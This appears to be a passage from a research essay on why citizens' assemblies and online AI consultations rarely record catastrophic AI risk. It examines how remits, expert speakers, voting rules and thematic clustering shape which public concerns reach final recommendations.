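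Members also objected to how the experts framed the subject. At a public session they asked whether it would be better to start from what is good for society than from technology. That evening they drew up their own starting questions, such as how they wanted to live, work and travel, and how to tackle climate change. Answering questions about what people want from life tends to lead to uses for AI, or reasons to do without it, more than to dangers.

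The organisers' exercise on the third day had a similar slant, since members wrote postcards from 2028 on the assumption that AI was going well. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) reports hopes for better cancer research, cheaper transport and affordable housing, and for a future that is "not frightening" because people have learned about AI. Earlier that day the panel had watched a recording of the summit's closing session, where officials presented their conclusions.

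### A catastrophe in the notes but not the recommendations

On the last morning the panel reviewed the summit and the Fringe. Members were glad that the governments at Bletchley had acknowledged the importance of AI safety, and that people had compared it to safety in nuclear power and aviation. Davies's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* lists five things they wanted to hear more about. One was "Practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction". The others were climate, the power of technologists, the harm AI already does through social media, and the role of citizens.

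Mentioning a weapon of mass destruction belongs at the top of the scale, with remarks that name mass death, so this is a clear case of lay participants raising catastrophic AI risk in a face-to-face process. It was hardly unprompted, because members had spent the week following a summit where governments discussed such dangers. The phrase doesn't imply that AI escapes human control, since people normally decide when to use a weapon. The bulletin doesn't show whether one member or all of them wanted this.

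The panel wrote its recommendations the same morning and presented them after lunch. They call for:

1. A global governing body for AI that includes citizens and the global south.
2. A British system of governance with citizens at its centre.
3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI across society.
4. Training and support for workers.
5. A continuing national conversation, with the panel kept in being.
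6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
7. Transparency, for example through something like an aircraft's black box.

None of them mentions weapons of mass destruction. The global body might have been partly a response to that danger, but the panel explained it as a way for regulators to cooperate. The black box is more revealing because it is meant to help investigators learn from an accident and prevent the next one. That suits errors in benefits decisions or self-driving cars, but it would be little use after a catastrophe that killed most people or left nobody in charge.

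Members wrote the recommendations themselves within hours of the review, so their giving the topic low priority explains the omission at least as well as the procedure does. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (Davies, 2023) provides some further evidence that members preferred to concentrate on the present. It lists a focus on today's problems, including the struggles of younger people and growing marginalisation, among the values they wanted to guide AI. The limits they proposed concerned inequality, discriminatory profiling and abuse of personal data. They also proposed limits on replacing people where human contact matters, as in courts, where a demand for human judges and jurors is a request for oversight.

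But the organisers' choices may also have had an effect. They later edited a chapter on the panel's views for the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Perspectives from the AI Fringe 2023*. The chapter includes the postcards from 2028 but omits the remark about weapons of mass destruction. It also argues that governments should judge their AI policy by whether it delivers public good rather than whether it prevented the worst harms. It isn't clear whether a panel member or an editor proposed this test. Someone who read only the chapter would conclude that the panel had no interest in catastrophe, but the bulletin shows that it did.

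An industry chapter in the same volume says that existential risks are important but outside the public's influence. The panel's request is a counterexample. Members with no technical training, some of whom had barely thought about AI a week earlier, asked for practical safety systems against mass destruction, which implies they thought somebody could build them.

### Panels on particular uses of AI

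Most recent processes have given participants much less freedom to choose the subject. In Ireland, an organisation that brings together patient groups, scientists and industry convened a citizens' jury on AI in health care. The 24 jurors met between September and December 2024 and made 25 recommendations. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), they wanted strong legislation and based their recommendations on the belief that AI in health care should always work alongside humans.

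This is a request for human oversight, and a remit limited to health care left little room for anything stronger.

The Global AI Dialogues held one-day workshops in six countries, including Germany, Japan, Nigeria and Bolivia, between July and December 2024. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*, by Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, reports that the organisers selected the 284 participants from volunteers to mix ages, sexes and levels of knowledge about AI. The participants split into small groups and discussed either generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material) or the processing of faces.

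Each group chose one of three prepared topics and a matching "what if" question. A group on generative AI might ask what would happen if public services adopted it. Members then mapped the direct and indirect consequences, using cards that described risks from the academic literature. They voted on the most significant consequences and assessed the likelihood and impact of each. Finally, they imagined a desirable future and worked backwards to the measures needed to reach it.

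The risks people identified in face processing fell into five groups: misuse and weak governance, inaccurate results, loss of rights, economic risks and environmental risks. For generative AI, participants wanted education, privacy, safety and sound regulation, among other things. None of these categories is about catastrophe, though some concerns grouped under "misuse" or "safety" could be.

If one person in twenty would raise catastrophe when asked an open question about AI, the 284 participants should have included about 14 such people. None shows up in the results, most likely because nobody asked them that question. Someone considering the effects of police face recognition will naturally think of wrongful arrests and surveillance.

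The method would suit catastrophic AI risk quite well because it asks for likelihood and impact separately, so a group can record a danger as improbable but enormous. A simple vote on importance would lose that distinction. However, participants voted on significance before they assessed likelihood and impact, so a danger that most of them thought remote could have dropped out before it was assessed. A future organiser could reverse the order and offer "What if companies built AI that people could no longer control?" as one of several topics. That question would name the danger for participants, but the groups' choice between topics would be a good measure of its priority.

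Taiwan's digital ministry held two workshops on generative AI in 2023. The organisers divided participants into six groups, on the government's own use of AI, new legal frameworks, identifying false information, open data, intellectual property, and education. They based these themes partly on 126 statements from an earlier online consultation. Participedia's *When AI Meets Governance* notes that most participants had a background in technology, so the workshops are only loosely comparable to ones with lay participants. The results concern retraining, support for industries that AI disrupts, and clear regulation. A participant who wanted to discuss loss of control would have had to raise it in a group on another topic, probably legal frameworks.

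Loss of control appears by name in a Swiss project on AI in daily life. SATW, the Swiss academy of engineering sciences, lists it ("perte de contrôle") in a diagram of the public's hopes and worries, along with dehumanisation, loss of knowledge and bias. The hopes include better decisions and relief for the health service. Given the other items, the phrase could refer to a doctor who no longer understands the computer's diagnosis, or to a patient who has lost control of her records. It could equally refer to a fear that machines would take over.

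The table places each process on the four-step scale by the strongest relevant concern in its published material.

| Process | What participants could choose | Strongest relevant concern | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPFL assembly, 2025 | Any issue concerning AI | Limits on autonomous decisions; AI perhaps developing too fast for politics | Human oversight, with a hint of "too powerful" |
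| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | Any issue, while following a safety summit | AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction | Mass death, but only in the panel's review of the summit |
| Irish citizens' jury, 2024 | Recommendations on health care | AI should work alongside humans | Human oversight |
| Global AI Dialogues, 2024 | Consequences of particular uses | Misuse and weak governance | Below the scale |
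| Taiwanese workshops, 2023 | Concerns within six themes | Disruption of jobs and industries | Below the scale |
| SATW project | Hopes and worries about AI | "Loss of control" | Anywhere from human oversight to escape from control |

Processes that limited people to particular uses of AI have produced nothing stronger than a request for oversight. They are poor evidence about whether lay participants care about catastrophe, however many people attend. The British panel and the Swiss assembly are more informative because they had the widest agendas. Only the British panel, which followed a safety summit, mentioned mass destruction. One would expect this if prompting matters, but the two groups also differed in size, country, year and many other ways.

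### A discussion that reached superintelligence

In late 2025, members of Project Save the World, a group concerned with global dangers, talked at length about AI, including superintelligence and extinction. Fifteen people paid to register for five weekly meetings and agreed to read articles and watch videos beforehand. Eight took part in the last session, including three Russian emigrants, an Indian engineer who campaigns for peace, and an Australian scientist who founded a climate organisation. The transcript of that session appears in Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

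The magazine presents the session as a good example of how citizens' assemblies work, while acknowledging that the organisers couldn't choose members by lot. It also differed from an assembly in an important way, because the moderator, Metta Spencer, read out a list of questions, starting with whether AI poses a serious threat to humanity. Nearly everyone agreed that it does or could. Alexey Prokhorenko, an interpreter, argued that even a risk of 2% or 5% would be unacceptable. Marilyn Krieger, who studies the behaviour of wild cats, thought it depended on how people design and use AI.

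Spencer then asked whether anyone needed to intervene in the design of AI to keep it from getting out of control. Nitin Sonawane, the Indian engineer, replied that people should act now to prevent a disaster when AI becomes superintelligent. He was the first to mention superintelligence in that session, but Spencer had already named the threat to humanity and the loss of control, and the group had been reading about AI for weeks. His answer is therefore evidence of what an informed person says after a strong prompt.

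Later Spencer raised what she considered the biggest question, whether AI might make irreversible decisions against human interests. She cited prominent AI researchers' warnings of extinction. Sonawane agreed that the threat was existential and wanted people to be able to update an AI or "kill" it. Leon Kosals, a professor, called AI's capacity to act on its own perhaps the most significant issue. On the four-step scale, these remarks fall under extinction and escape from human control.

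Participants also had many ideas about what to do. They debated whether a pause in development would work, and most doubted that every country would observe one. Brian von Herzen, the climate scientist, suggested that satellites could detect the heat from buildings where companies train large models. Others discussed international "red lines" and compared AI with nuclear weapons, which are easier to monitor. This weakens the suggestion that catastrophe is too difficult a subject for lay participants to turn into proposals. The evidence is limited, however, because these people had chosen to spend five weeks on the subject and several had scientific training.

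Even here, people often turned to other problems. When Spencer asked how worried they were about extinction, Rose Dyson, who studies the effects of violent video games, answered that they should be very worried, then immediately raised data centres' use of water and electricity. Von Herzen kept returning to whether many people or only a few would control AI. If Spencer had asked only what concerned them about AI, the group might well have spent most of the session on ownership.

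The discussion differed from the Swiss assembly in who attended, what they had read and what the moderator asked, so its attention to extinction can't be attributed to any one of these differences. But Spencer's list of questions did ensure that unemployment, inequality, deepfakes and loss of control each got a share of the time, whereas subjects in the Swiss assembly had to compete for five places.

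## Online consultations in which participants write the statements

In June 2023, 1,000 Americans voted online on what would make AI safe for the public. Statements about AI taking over scored better on average than statements about AI's social and economic effects, but the organisers omitted takeover from their headline findings.

Online consultations should make it easier to raise a concern that few people share, because participants don't have to speak in front of strangers. But the organisers still have a lot of influence, since they write the seed statements, decide which submissions to accept and choose which results to report.

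### How a wiki survey works

A wiki survey is a questionnaire that respondents help to write. Salganik and Levy (2015), in *Wiki Surveys*, describe the version on the website All Our Ideas. A respondent sees two statements and picks one, or says that she can't decide, then sees another pair. She can continue for as long as she likes and add her own statements, which later respondents will see if the organisers approve them.

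Respondents choose between paired statements, so they can't call everything important, and their votes are evidence of what they prioritise. They also can't choose which pairs they see, which makes it hard for a few campaigners to push up a favourite statement.

Each statement gets a score from 0 to 100. This is the estimated chance that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer it to a randomly chosen other statement. The simplest estimate is the share of comparisons it wins, so a statement with 35 wins and 65 losses would score 35. But some statements face stronger opponents than others, and people who leave early never see the statements that others add later. Salganik and Levy therefore use all the votes to estimate how much each respondent values each statement, and then calculate

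*sᵢ = 100 × [1 / (J × (K − 1))] × Σⱼ Σₖ Φ(θⱼᵢ − θⱼₖ)*

Here *J* is the number of respondents, *K* is the number of statements, and *θⱼᵢ* is how much respondent *j* values statement *i*. The sums run over all respondents and over every statement *k* other than *i*. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns a difference in value into a chance of winning. Two statements that a respondent values equally each have a 50% chance, and a statement valued one unit more than the other has an 84% chance.

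Suppose there are three statements, about takeover, jobs and privacy, and two respondents. Ann values the takeover statement one unit above each of the others, so it has an 84% chance of winning either comparison. Ben values it half a unit below the jobs statement and one unit below the privacy statement, so its chances are 31% and 16%. The average of the four chances is about 54%, so the takeover statement scores 54.

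That score looks like mild approval, although Ann puts takeover first and Ben puts it last. A statement can therefore get a middling score even when a minority strongly supports it. Scores are also relative, because the average over all statements is always 50, however worried or relaxed people are.

Respondents' own statements can score very well. When New York City used the site to ask how to make the city greener, the mayor's office began with 25 ideas and accepted 244 more from respondents. They wrote eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas. On average, respondents' ideas scored lower than the office's, but their scores varied more. The winning idea called for a ban on fracking near the city's water supply. Officials told Salganik and Levy that they would have written about protecting the watershed instead. A change of wording can make an existing idea much more popular, so the score of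 a single statement about catastrophe is a poor guide to how people feel about the danger.

### The 2023 exercise with OpenAI

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports the best-documented early use of a wiki survey on AI risk. The Project, an American non-profit that organises public input into AI development, ran the survey on All Our Ideas for two weeks. The participants matched the American population on age, sex, income and region. OpenAI agreed in advance to consider and respond to the results.

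Participants voted on ways to complete a sentence about AI and public safety that ended "I want to make sure…". The prompt was easily broad enough to include catastrophic risks, but the organisers hoped the results would help researchers design evaluations (tests of how AI models behave), and they wrote their seed statements with that in mind.

The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool. Participants wrote the other 44, about a third, compared with nine-tenths in New York, but they still wrote all five of the highest-scoring statements.

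The organisers then sorted the statements into 15 categories and ranked these by average score.

| Rank | Category | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | 5 |
| 2 | Understanding | 5 |
| 3 | Governance | 32 |
| 4 | Misuse | 19 |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | 12 |
| 6 | Advanced AI | 10 |
| 7 | Ecosystem (the structure of the AI industry) | 6 |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | 14 |
| 9 | Social and economic | 21 |
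| 10 | Legality | 5 |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | 18 |
| 12 | Cognitive impact | 3 |
| 13 | Wellbeing | 4 |
| 14 | Accessibility and who is affected | 9 |
| 15 | Non-interference (fear of too much regulation) | 3 |

The counts add up to 166, so some statements presumably belong to more than one category.

The category "Advanced AI", which includes AI agents taking over or developing survival instincts, came sixth overall and third among the 11 categories that describe a type of risk. The top three categories overall are about how to deal with risks in general. Concern about catastrophe may also have contributed to the score for misuse, the highest-ranked type of risk, since that category includes using AI to make biological weapons.

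This result fits poorly with the low-priority explanation. People had to choose between statements, and those about takeover did better on average than those about discrimination, copyright or mental health. The result agrees with the British and Swiss surveys in which many people chose loss of control as one of a few priorities. Messages about existential risk came last in the American and British message tests, but those tests measured what would make people act, not what people think AI safety should cover.

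The table gives only a rough comparison with jobs, because the social and economic category also contains statements about economic growth, democracy and the environment. Unpopular statements on those subjects could have lowered the category's average, and a plain statement about people losing their jobs might have scored higher than every statement about takeover.

### An unpopular comparison with nuclear weapons

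However, the statement "AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons" scored 35, the third-lowest of all 136 statements. Someone could cite this result as evidence that the public has little patience with talk of catastrophe.

The statement combines a danger with a drastic remedy, so a voter who fears advanced AI may still reject it because they don't want governments to treat AI like nuclear weapons. Voters did want regulation, since a statement in favor of sufficient regulation came second with a score of 66.

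The statement also doesn't fit the sentence it is supposed to finish. Read literally, the completed sentence is a request to make sure that AI models *are* dangerous. Another statement near the bottom is a request to make sure that a language model "does just repeat" whatever its user will agree with, where the writer almost certainly meant "doesn't". Some of the low scores may reflect confusing wording as much as unpopular ideas.

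### Who wrote the statements about takeover

The Collective Intelligence Project's report doesn't say how many of the ten statements on advanced AI came from participants. If participants wrote the same share of those ten as they did of the whole pool, they wrote about three.

The number matters because a seed statement prompts participants to consider its subject. If the organisers wrote all ten, the ranking shows only that people give takeover fairly high priority once someone else has raised it. If participants wrote several, some people also thought the subject important enough to raise themselves.

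Even the exact number of statements about takeover would probably understate how many participants wanted to raise it, because the moderators removed duplicates. If one participant in twenty would bring up takeover without a cue, roughly the rate in Pew's survey, that would be 50 of the 1,000. Some of them would see a seed statement on the subject, vote for it and write nothing. Others would submit their own version, and the moderators would reject it as a duplicate. All 50 could therefore have wanted to raise takeover without adding a statement to the pool. Better evidence would be all the submissions before moderation, along with the statements each participant had already seen.

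The moderators also removed nonsense, offensive or irrelevant remarks, and anything they could not act on. Their example of the last kind is a statement that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". The participant who wrote it may have feared extinction or may only have disliked chatbots.

The rule is understandable, since nobody can design an evaluation around a request not to build AI. But it works against people who think AI is too dangerous for anyone to develop. In this case, a participant expressed that view, and the process removed it before others could vote on it. The report gives only this example, so the rule's effect on the results could have been large or negligible.

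### From the ranking to the headline findings

The report's four main findings are that people want regulation, care more about good governance than about any specific risk, want to avoid overreliance on technology that nobody understands, and worry about misuse. Neither these findings nor the six recommendations mention advanced AI. An appendix lists it as a category and suggests evaluations for "power-seeking, misaligned, agentic, or existentially risky behavior".

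The organisers don't seem to have singled out catastrophe for omission, since performance and truthfulness ranked one place higher and didn't get a finding of its own either. Overreliance did get one, even though cognitive impact, the category closest to many of the worries described under that heading, ranked only twelfth. The organisers had reasons for this: the highest-scoring statement warned of overreliance, and the category on understanding AI came second. Still, the choice shows how much a summary's findings depend on whether it starts from individual statements or from categories. Takeover did fairly well as a category but had no statement in the top five.

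The report may also have classified some concern about losing control under another heading. After the vote, six participants met OpenAI for a roundtable. One feared that AI would eventually make every decision better than people do, that governments would come to rely on it, and that this would "make us lose control over our life". The report treats the remark as an example of institutional overreliance.

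The heading is accurate, but it makes the fear sound milder than it was. Someone who reads only "overreliance" will probably think of students who can no longer write an essay. The speaker was describing people handing control to AI, rather than AI escaping human control. If the handover were permanent and general, it would count as a catastrophic AI risk.

Later documents relied on the headline findings. OpenAI's response discusses overreliance but does not mention takeover. *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), published by the Citizens Foundation, which provides the All Our Ideas platform, repeats the same four findings. Neither document reports that participants ranked advanced AI third among types of risk.

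### Polis and the Recursive Public

Polis, another popular consultation tool, shows participants one statement at a time. They agree, disagree or pass, and can submit statements of their own. The software records how each person voted and groups people with similar voting patterns. This helps organisers find statements that otherwise opposed groups support.

Polis is much less useful for measuring priorities, because participants can agree with everything. Suppose 80% agree that schools should teach children about AI, and 80% agree that governments should prepare for AI that escapes human control. The two statements would tie on Polis, even though nine out of ten participants might choose the one about schools if they had to pick.

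*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports on several Polis consultations that OpenAI funded. The British think tank Chatham House ran them with the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and a research organisation, the AI Objectives Institute. The most open consultation asked an international group to identify priorities for governing AI.

The site collected 389 statements. At least 70% of voters agreed on 307 of them, and at least 90% agreed on 171. With so much agreement, it is hard to tell from the votes which concerns people would put first.

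Many of these participants were not lay people. About half of the 528 people in the international group worked in or around AI. The organisers had advertised in several newsletters, including that of Effective Altruism London, part of a movement whose members often worry about catastrophic AI risk. Such a group would probably raise the subject more readily than the public does.

Yet none of the nine topics in the published analysis is about catastrophe, while three are about the environment. The closest is a remark under international governance that most voters rejected putting all AI development under a single company or state. Some participants who were thinking about artificial general intelligence had proposed this. They may have feared losing control of such a system, but the analysis doesn't include their reasons.

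The organisers' method of producing those topics could easily have hidden statements about extinction. They used the tool Talk to the City, which groups statements by meaning, whereas Polis groups people by their votes. Before mapping the statements, they dropped any that had five votes or fewer, and any on which less than 75% of voters gave the same answer. That left 250 of the 389 statements.

People are divided in polls on whether AI could wipe out humanity, so a statement that it could might well have split voters 60 to 40. The 75% rule would then have kept it off the map, even if hundreds of people had voted on it. The rule removes statements on which a large minority disagrees, although Devine and colleagues hoped that grouping statements by meaning would keep minority opinions from being obscured.

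An analyst then named the topics by hand, and Devine and colleagues acknowledge that another analyst could have reached different conclusions. They also don't separate participants' statements from the organisers' seed statements, so even the remark about artificial general intelligence may not reflect an unprompted concern.

The organisers presented the topics with the most agreement as priorities, including digital rights and the environmental impact of AI. They recommended looking further into divisive subjects but took up only one themselves, whether an AI model's answers on matters such as women's rights should vary with local law and culture.

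### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project has since run a much larger series of consultations called the Global Dialogues. In each round, it asks about a thousand people in 50 to 70 countries for their views. The series is separate from the similarly named workshops on particular uses of AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's earlier work with Anthropic on public input into how a language model should behave.

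Participants use Remesh, a platform described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of peacebuilding. A moderator sends an open question and participants write their answers. They then vote on other people's answers by agreeing or disagreeing and by choosing between pairs, so the organisers can measure both agreement and priority. A session typically has around ten questions and takes between 15 minutes and an hour.

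This design largely solves the problem of authorship, because participants write their own answers to an open question, including any that mention extinction, before voting on other people's answers to it. But the organisers still choose the question. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, outside partners can help create a round on a topic that interests them. Suggested topics include AI and faith, communication between species, and how people in the global south understand AI safety. The sixth round was about AI agents.

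The first round probably gave participants the most opportunity to raise catastrophic risk, because it centred on their hopes and fears about AI. By the end of 2025 there had been seven rounds. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarises their findings on trust, emotional support, companionship, children and work. For example, 55% expected AI to make good jobs harder to find, and 87% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it.

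The summary has no result on catastrophe. This could mean that few participants wrote about it, that other participants voted those statements down, or that the organisers found other results more interesting. Many of the published figures look like answers to ordinary survey questions, which Remesh sessions also include. The organisers choose the topics of those questions.

The result closest to loss of control is that 37% agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The roundtable participant in 2023 had feared something similar, that governments and other people would come to depend on AI because it made better decisions. The same prediction can evidently be treated as a danger in one consultation and as a sign of trust in another.

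The organisers publish the data from every round, so other researchers could place the first-round answers on the four-step scale and count how many people named extinction or escape from human control. They could then check whether other participants agreed with those answers, and whether they preferred them to answers about jobs. This would be one of the better available tests of the three explanations, because participants wrote their answers before they voted.

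*The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) finds that the sample, which the organisers call representative, matches the world's population very well by sex and fairly well by continent, but poorly by country, sex and age together. About two-thirds of the sample would have to be in different groups to match the population on that combined measure, so the results would not quite represent world opinion.

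### A small British consultation in 2026

Polis can also work much like an ordinary questionnaire. In March 2026, 62 people took part in a British consultation on the uses of AI they would accept in care, government and everyday public life. *Polis Deliberation Mirror*, a website that displays the results, marks only one account as an author of statements. The other participants apparently voted on that person's 20 statements and added none of their own.

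None of the 20 statements is about catastrophe. The statement with the most support, at 94%, was that schools should teach children to question what AI tells them. An independent body with the power to shut down harmful AI systems had 74% support, and slowing down on AI until people better understand its effects had 62%. Neither result shows whether voters had catastrophe in mind.

The website groups like-minded voters and ranks statements partly by their support in the group that likes them least. This is a sensible way to look for common ground, but it lowers the rank of any concern that one group feels strongly about and another doesn't share. Slowing down came sixteenth of the 20, with 73% support in one group but only 50% in another.

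## How remits, speakers and voting narrow the list

The organisers of the Belgian panel on AI influenced its agenda in several well-documented ways, but there is little evidence that they kept catastrophic AI risk off it. They narrowed the agenda mostly before anyone voted, through the questions they asked and the experts they invited.

*Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) gives the most detailed outside account of the panel. Both researchers attended all three weekends in early 2024, followed the plenary sessions and sat in on French-speaking small groups. They never mention extinction or AI escaping human control. But they focused mainly on the influence of technology companies and couldn't follow the Dutch-speaking groups, so members may have raised either subject without the researchers reporting it.

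### The remit

The organisers asked the panel what it thought about the further development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities it saw in the technology, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years.

The question about risks was broad enough to include any catastrophe. Petit and Oleart object that the organisers took AI's development for granted, so members couldn't contest whether it should go ahead. A member who thought AI might kill everyone could still say so, but the most obvious response, not building it, was out of scope. People may hesitate to bring up a danger if they aren't allowed to propose what they consider the remedy. Moderators of the 2023 online survey on AI safety excluded a similar view when they rejected a statement against "dabbling" in AI.

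At least one member seems to have shared the organisers' assumption, since one line of the poem that opens the panel's report describes a world without AI as gone.

The five-year horizon may also have mattered. Some of Rethink Priorities' respondents seemed to expect the danger in thirty years, and someone with that view might reasonably leave it out of advice for the next five.

The organisers also deliberately left out how AI works, explaining in the report of the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union that citizens' expertise is "social and human, not technological". For catastrophic risk, this could be the most important exclusion. A common argument that people could lose control of AI is that developers train systems instead of programming each behaviour, so they can't be sure what goals a system has acquired. Members could fear machines taking over without knowing this,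 but they would struggle to defend that fear to a sceptical neighbour.

Within these limits the panel was quite open. The organisers gave no initial briefing because they wanted to start from what members already thought and felt about AI. *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI* (Wetherall-Grujić, 2024) reports that members chose six areas of focus at the first meeting: the environment, defence and security, health, the EU's place in the world, work and education, and democracy and media. One of the organisers said that many people had expressed fears about AI, but did not say what they were.

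### Speakers and demonstrations

On the first day, members saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications in fields such as medicine, defence and recruitment. They chose their themes the next day. A demonstration of a working product leads people to ask how it could be used or misused, and gives them little reason to think about future systems that nobody can switch off.

More than 40 experts, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, contributed over the three weekends. Petit and Oleart found that the experts spoke mainly about AI's potential, with deepfakes a notable exception. Trade unions and digital rights groups were absent.

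Expert input probably influenced the nine key messages. The message on work cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will change about 60% of jobs and eliminate 7%. In the message on the environment, members write that they learned that watching one online video 14 billion times uses as much energy as every household in Ghent uses in a year. A separate message covers deepfakes, and in it members demand that the EU classify them as high risk.

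Members would probably have raised jobs and deepfakes without the speakers, since both are common worries in polls. The environment is a better test of the speakers' influence. Fewer people mentioned environmental costs than existential risk in Anthropic's interviews, yet the environment became a key message and catastrophe didn't. Good information from a speaker may explain part of the difference. But members chose the environment as a theme at the first meeting, and Belgians were already used to discussing the climate, so the speakers may only have added detail.

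The most troubling episode came later. Petit and Oleart report that the organisers were concerned about how critical of AI members were in the early sessions, and changed the choice of experts for the last session to "re-balance" this. Petit and Oleart say no expert had attacked AI outright. The change is good evidence that the organisers had a view of what a reasonable panel would conclude. But it can't explain why catastrophe was not among the themes, because members had chosen those two months earlier.

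The organisers also gave members a list of books, films and television series, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer kills most of a spaceship's crew. Petit and Oleart criticise the list for giving members an abstract, theatrical picture of AI. Members who looked at the list had at least a weak prompt about machines turning on people.

Members became less worried over the three weekends. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the development of AI worried them fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and their trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8. But a concern can evidently stay on the list while people become much less worried about it. Members' agreement that AI threatens employment fell further, from 2.9 to 1.5, and work is still the first of the nine key messages. The overall drop in worry therefore doesn't show that the panel reassured them out of any fear of catastrophe.

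### Facilitators' questions and interruptions

Facilitators influence what people raise partly through the questions they ask in small groups. On the first weekend, the Belgian groups discussed how AI might affect members' personal and professional lives. Most people will answer that question with something about work, school or health. On the second weekend, they discussed which effects on society were desirable or undesirable, and who would be affected. Those questions leave more room to raise catastrophic risk, but by then each group was discussing a particular theme.

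Facilitators can also stop people from speaking. After a talk on AI and defence, one member observed that speakers often mentioned the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in its war in Gaza. According to Petit and Oleart, a moderator interrupted the member and turned to somebody else. The expert later briefly acknowledged the point. The panel's report has a section on AI in defence, but it mentions neither Israel nor Gaza.

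This is a single documented case of a member voicing a concern that the final report omits, and the subject was unusually divisive. There is no sign that a moderator ever cut off a remark about extinction. People would be more likely to smile at a remark about killer robots than to interrupt it, though a smile might be enough to end the discussion.

Organisers rarely admit to steering a discussion as openly as Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) do in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*. They convened a citizens' jury in Brussels to consider a hypothetical AI system that would ration electricity during a shortage. Early in the planning, they told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether anyone should use AI for this at all, because the project was about AI. One juror complained in a questionnaire that the process was biased because there was no debate about whether AI was necessary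 or desirable.

The researchers also asked the jurors to write a utopian or dystopian story about the system, an exercise in which catastrophe could easily have come up. But the jury's main output was a list of principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Pop Stefanija and Heyman acknowledge that it looks much like the lists experts produce without consulting anyone. Even when a facilitator invites people to imagine the worst, the final list can leave it out because the required format has no place for a story.

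### How many people would name catastrophe

If each person in a group of *n* independently has a chance *p* of naming catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

and the expected number who do is *n × p*. The best available figure for *p* is probably the 6.7% who raised existential risk in Anthropic's interviews.

| People in the group | Chance that at least one names catastrophe | Expected number who name it |
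|---|---|---|
| 8 (a small discussion group) | 43% | 0.5 |
| 12 (the People's Panel on AI) | 56% | 0.8 |
| 40 (the Swiss assembly) | 94% | 2.7 |
| 60 (the Belgian panel) | 98% | 4.0 |

Someone at the Belgian panel probably named a catastrophe, but the subject is unlikely to have been popular. Four people out of sixty can't win a vote on their own. The same share of a forty-person assembly would be fewer than three people, and they would need to persuade at least 27 others to reach 75% support.

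Dropouts make small groups even less reliable. Of the 20 people selected for the Brussels jury, 14 came to the first session and nine to the last. On these figures, the chance that the group included someone who would name catastrophe fell from 75% with 20 people to 46% with nine.

The calculation assumes independence, which is unrealistic because members of the same assembly hear the same speakers and read the same news. Suppose that something makes the subject topical in half of all assemblies, giving each member a 12.4% chance of naming it, and that the chance is only 1% in the other half. The average is still 6.7%, but the chance that at least one person in a randomly chosen assembly of forty names catastrophe falls from 94% to about 66%, so about a third of assemblies would not mention it.

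The 6.7% figure may also be wrong for an assembly. It comes from private conversations with a chatbot and covers a broad category of fears. An assembly gives people many more hours to think of concerns, which should raise the figure, but having to speak in front of strangers should lower it.

A participant who raises catastrophic AI risk will usually be the only one at their table to do so. With tables of eight, only one person would raise it at about 77% of the tables where it comes up.

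### Why a lone concern may go no further

Groups tend to discuss what all their members already know. Stasser, Taylor and Hanna tested this in 1989 by asking students, in groups of three or six, to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. The researchers gave some of the information about the candidates to everyone in a group and divided the rest among the members. On average the groups discussed 46% of the shared information but only 18% of the information that a single member held. The gap was larger in the groups of six.

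Simple probability explains much of this narrowing, even when nobody suppresses a subject. Suppose everyone at a table of eight has thought about deepfakes, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning them. The chance that the subject comes up is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. If only one person has thought about AI escaping human control, and is equally likely to mention it, the chance is 30%.

The shared-information effect is a poor explanation for the silence if the concern is as common as polls suggest. At the 63% found in the Swiss survey, about five people at a table of eight would share it. If each of them had a 30% chance of raising it, the subject would come up 83% of the time. The research on this effect therefore better explains why groups leave out detailed arguments about catastrophe, which few members know, than why they leave out the worry itself. The students in that research were also exchanging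 facts about candidates rather than talking about their fears.

People may also keep quiet because they fear standing alone. In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who believe their opinion is unpopular tend not to voice it, which makes it seem rarer than it is and silences still more people. She called this the spiral of silence. A 2018 review of 66 studies by Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski found a weak positive correlation, about 0.1, between how much support people thought their opinion had and how willing they were to express it.

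But Rethink Priorities' respondents overestimated how many others thought extinction likely within ten years. Someone who holds this view therefore probably thinks more people agree with her than actually do, which should make her more willing to speak, though she still expects to be in the minority. A facilitator who gives everyone a turn would probably make it easier still. Fear of isolation may keep some people from mentioning catastrophe, but on this evidence it is unlikely to silence most of those who want to.

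### Clustering into themes

None of the six areas that the Belgian members chose clearly covers catastrophic risk. Someone worried about AI escaping human control would probably have joined the group on defence and security. That group seems to have discussed weapons, since the report's section on defence says that humans must bear the ultimate responsibility in war. It even suggests that a machine, being unemotional, might sometimes decide against entering a conflict. A member's fear of runaway machines could have been recorded as a request for human oversight.

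In the panel's report, "losing control" refers to a worry about trade and values. Under the heading on the EU's position in the world, members write that Europe risks losing control over which AI products companies develop, because it depends on foreign suppliers.

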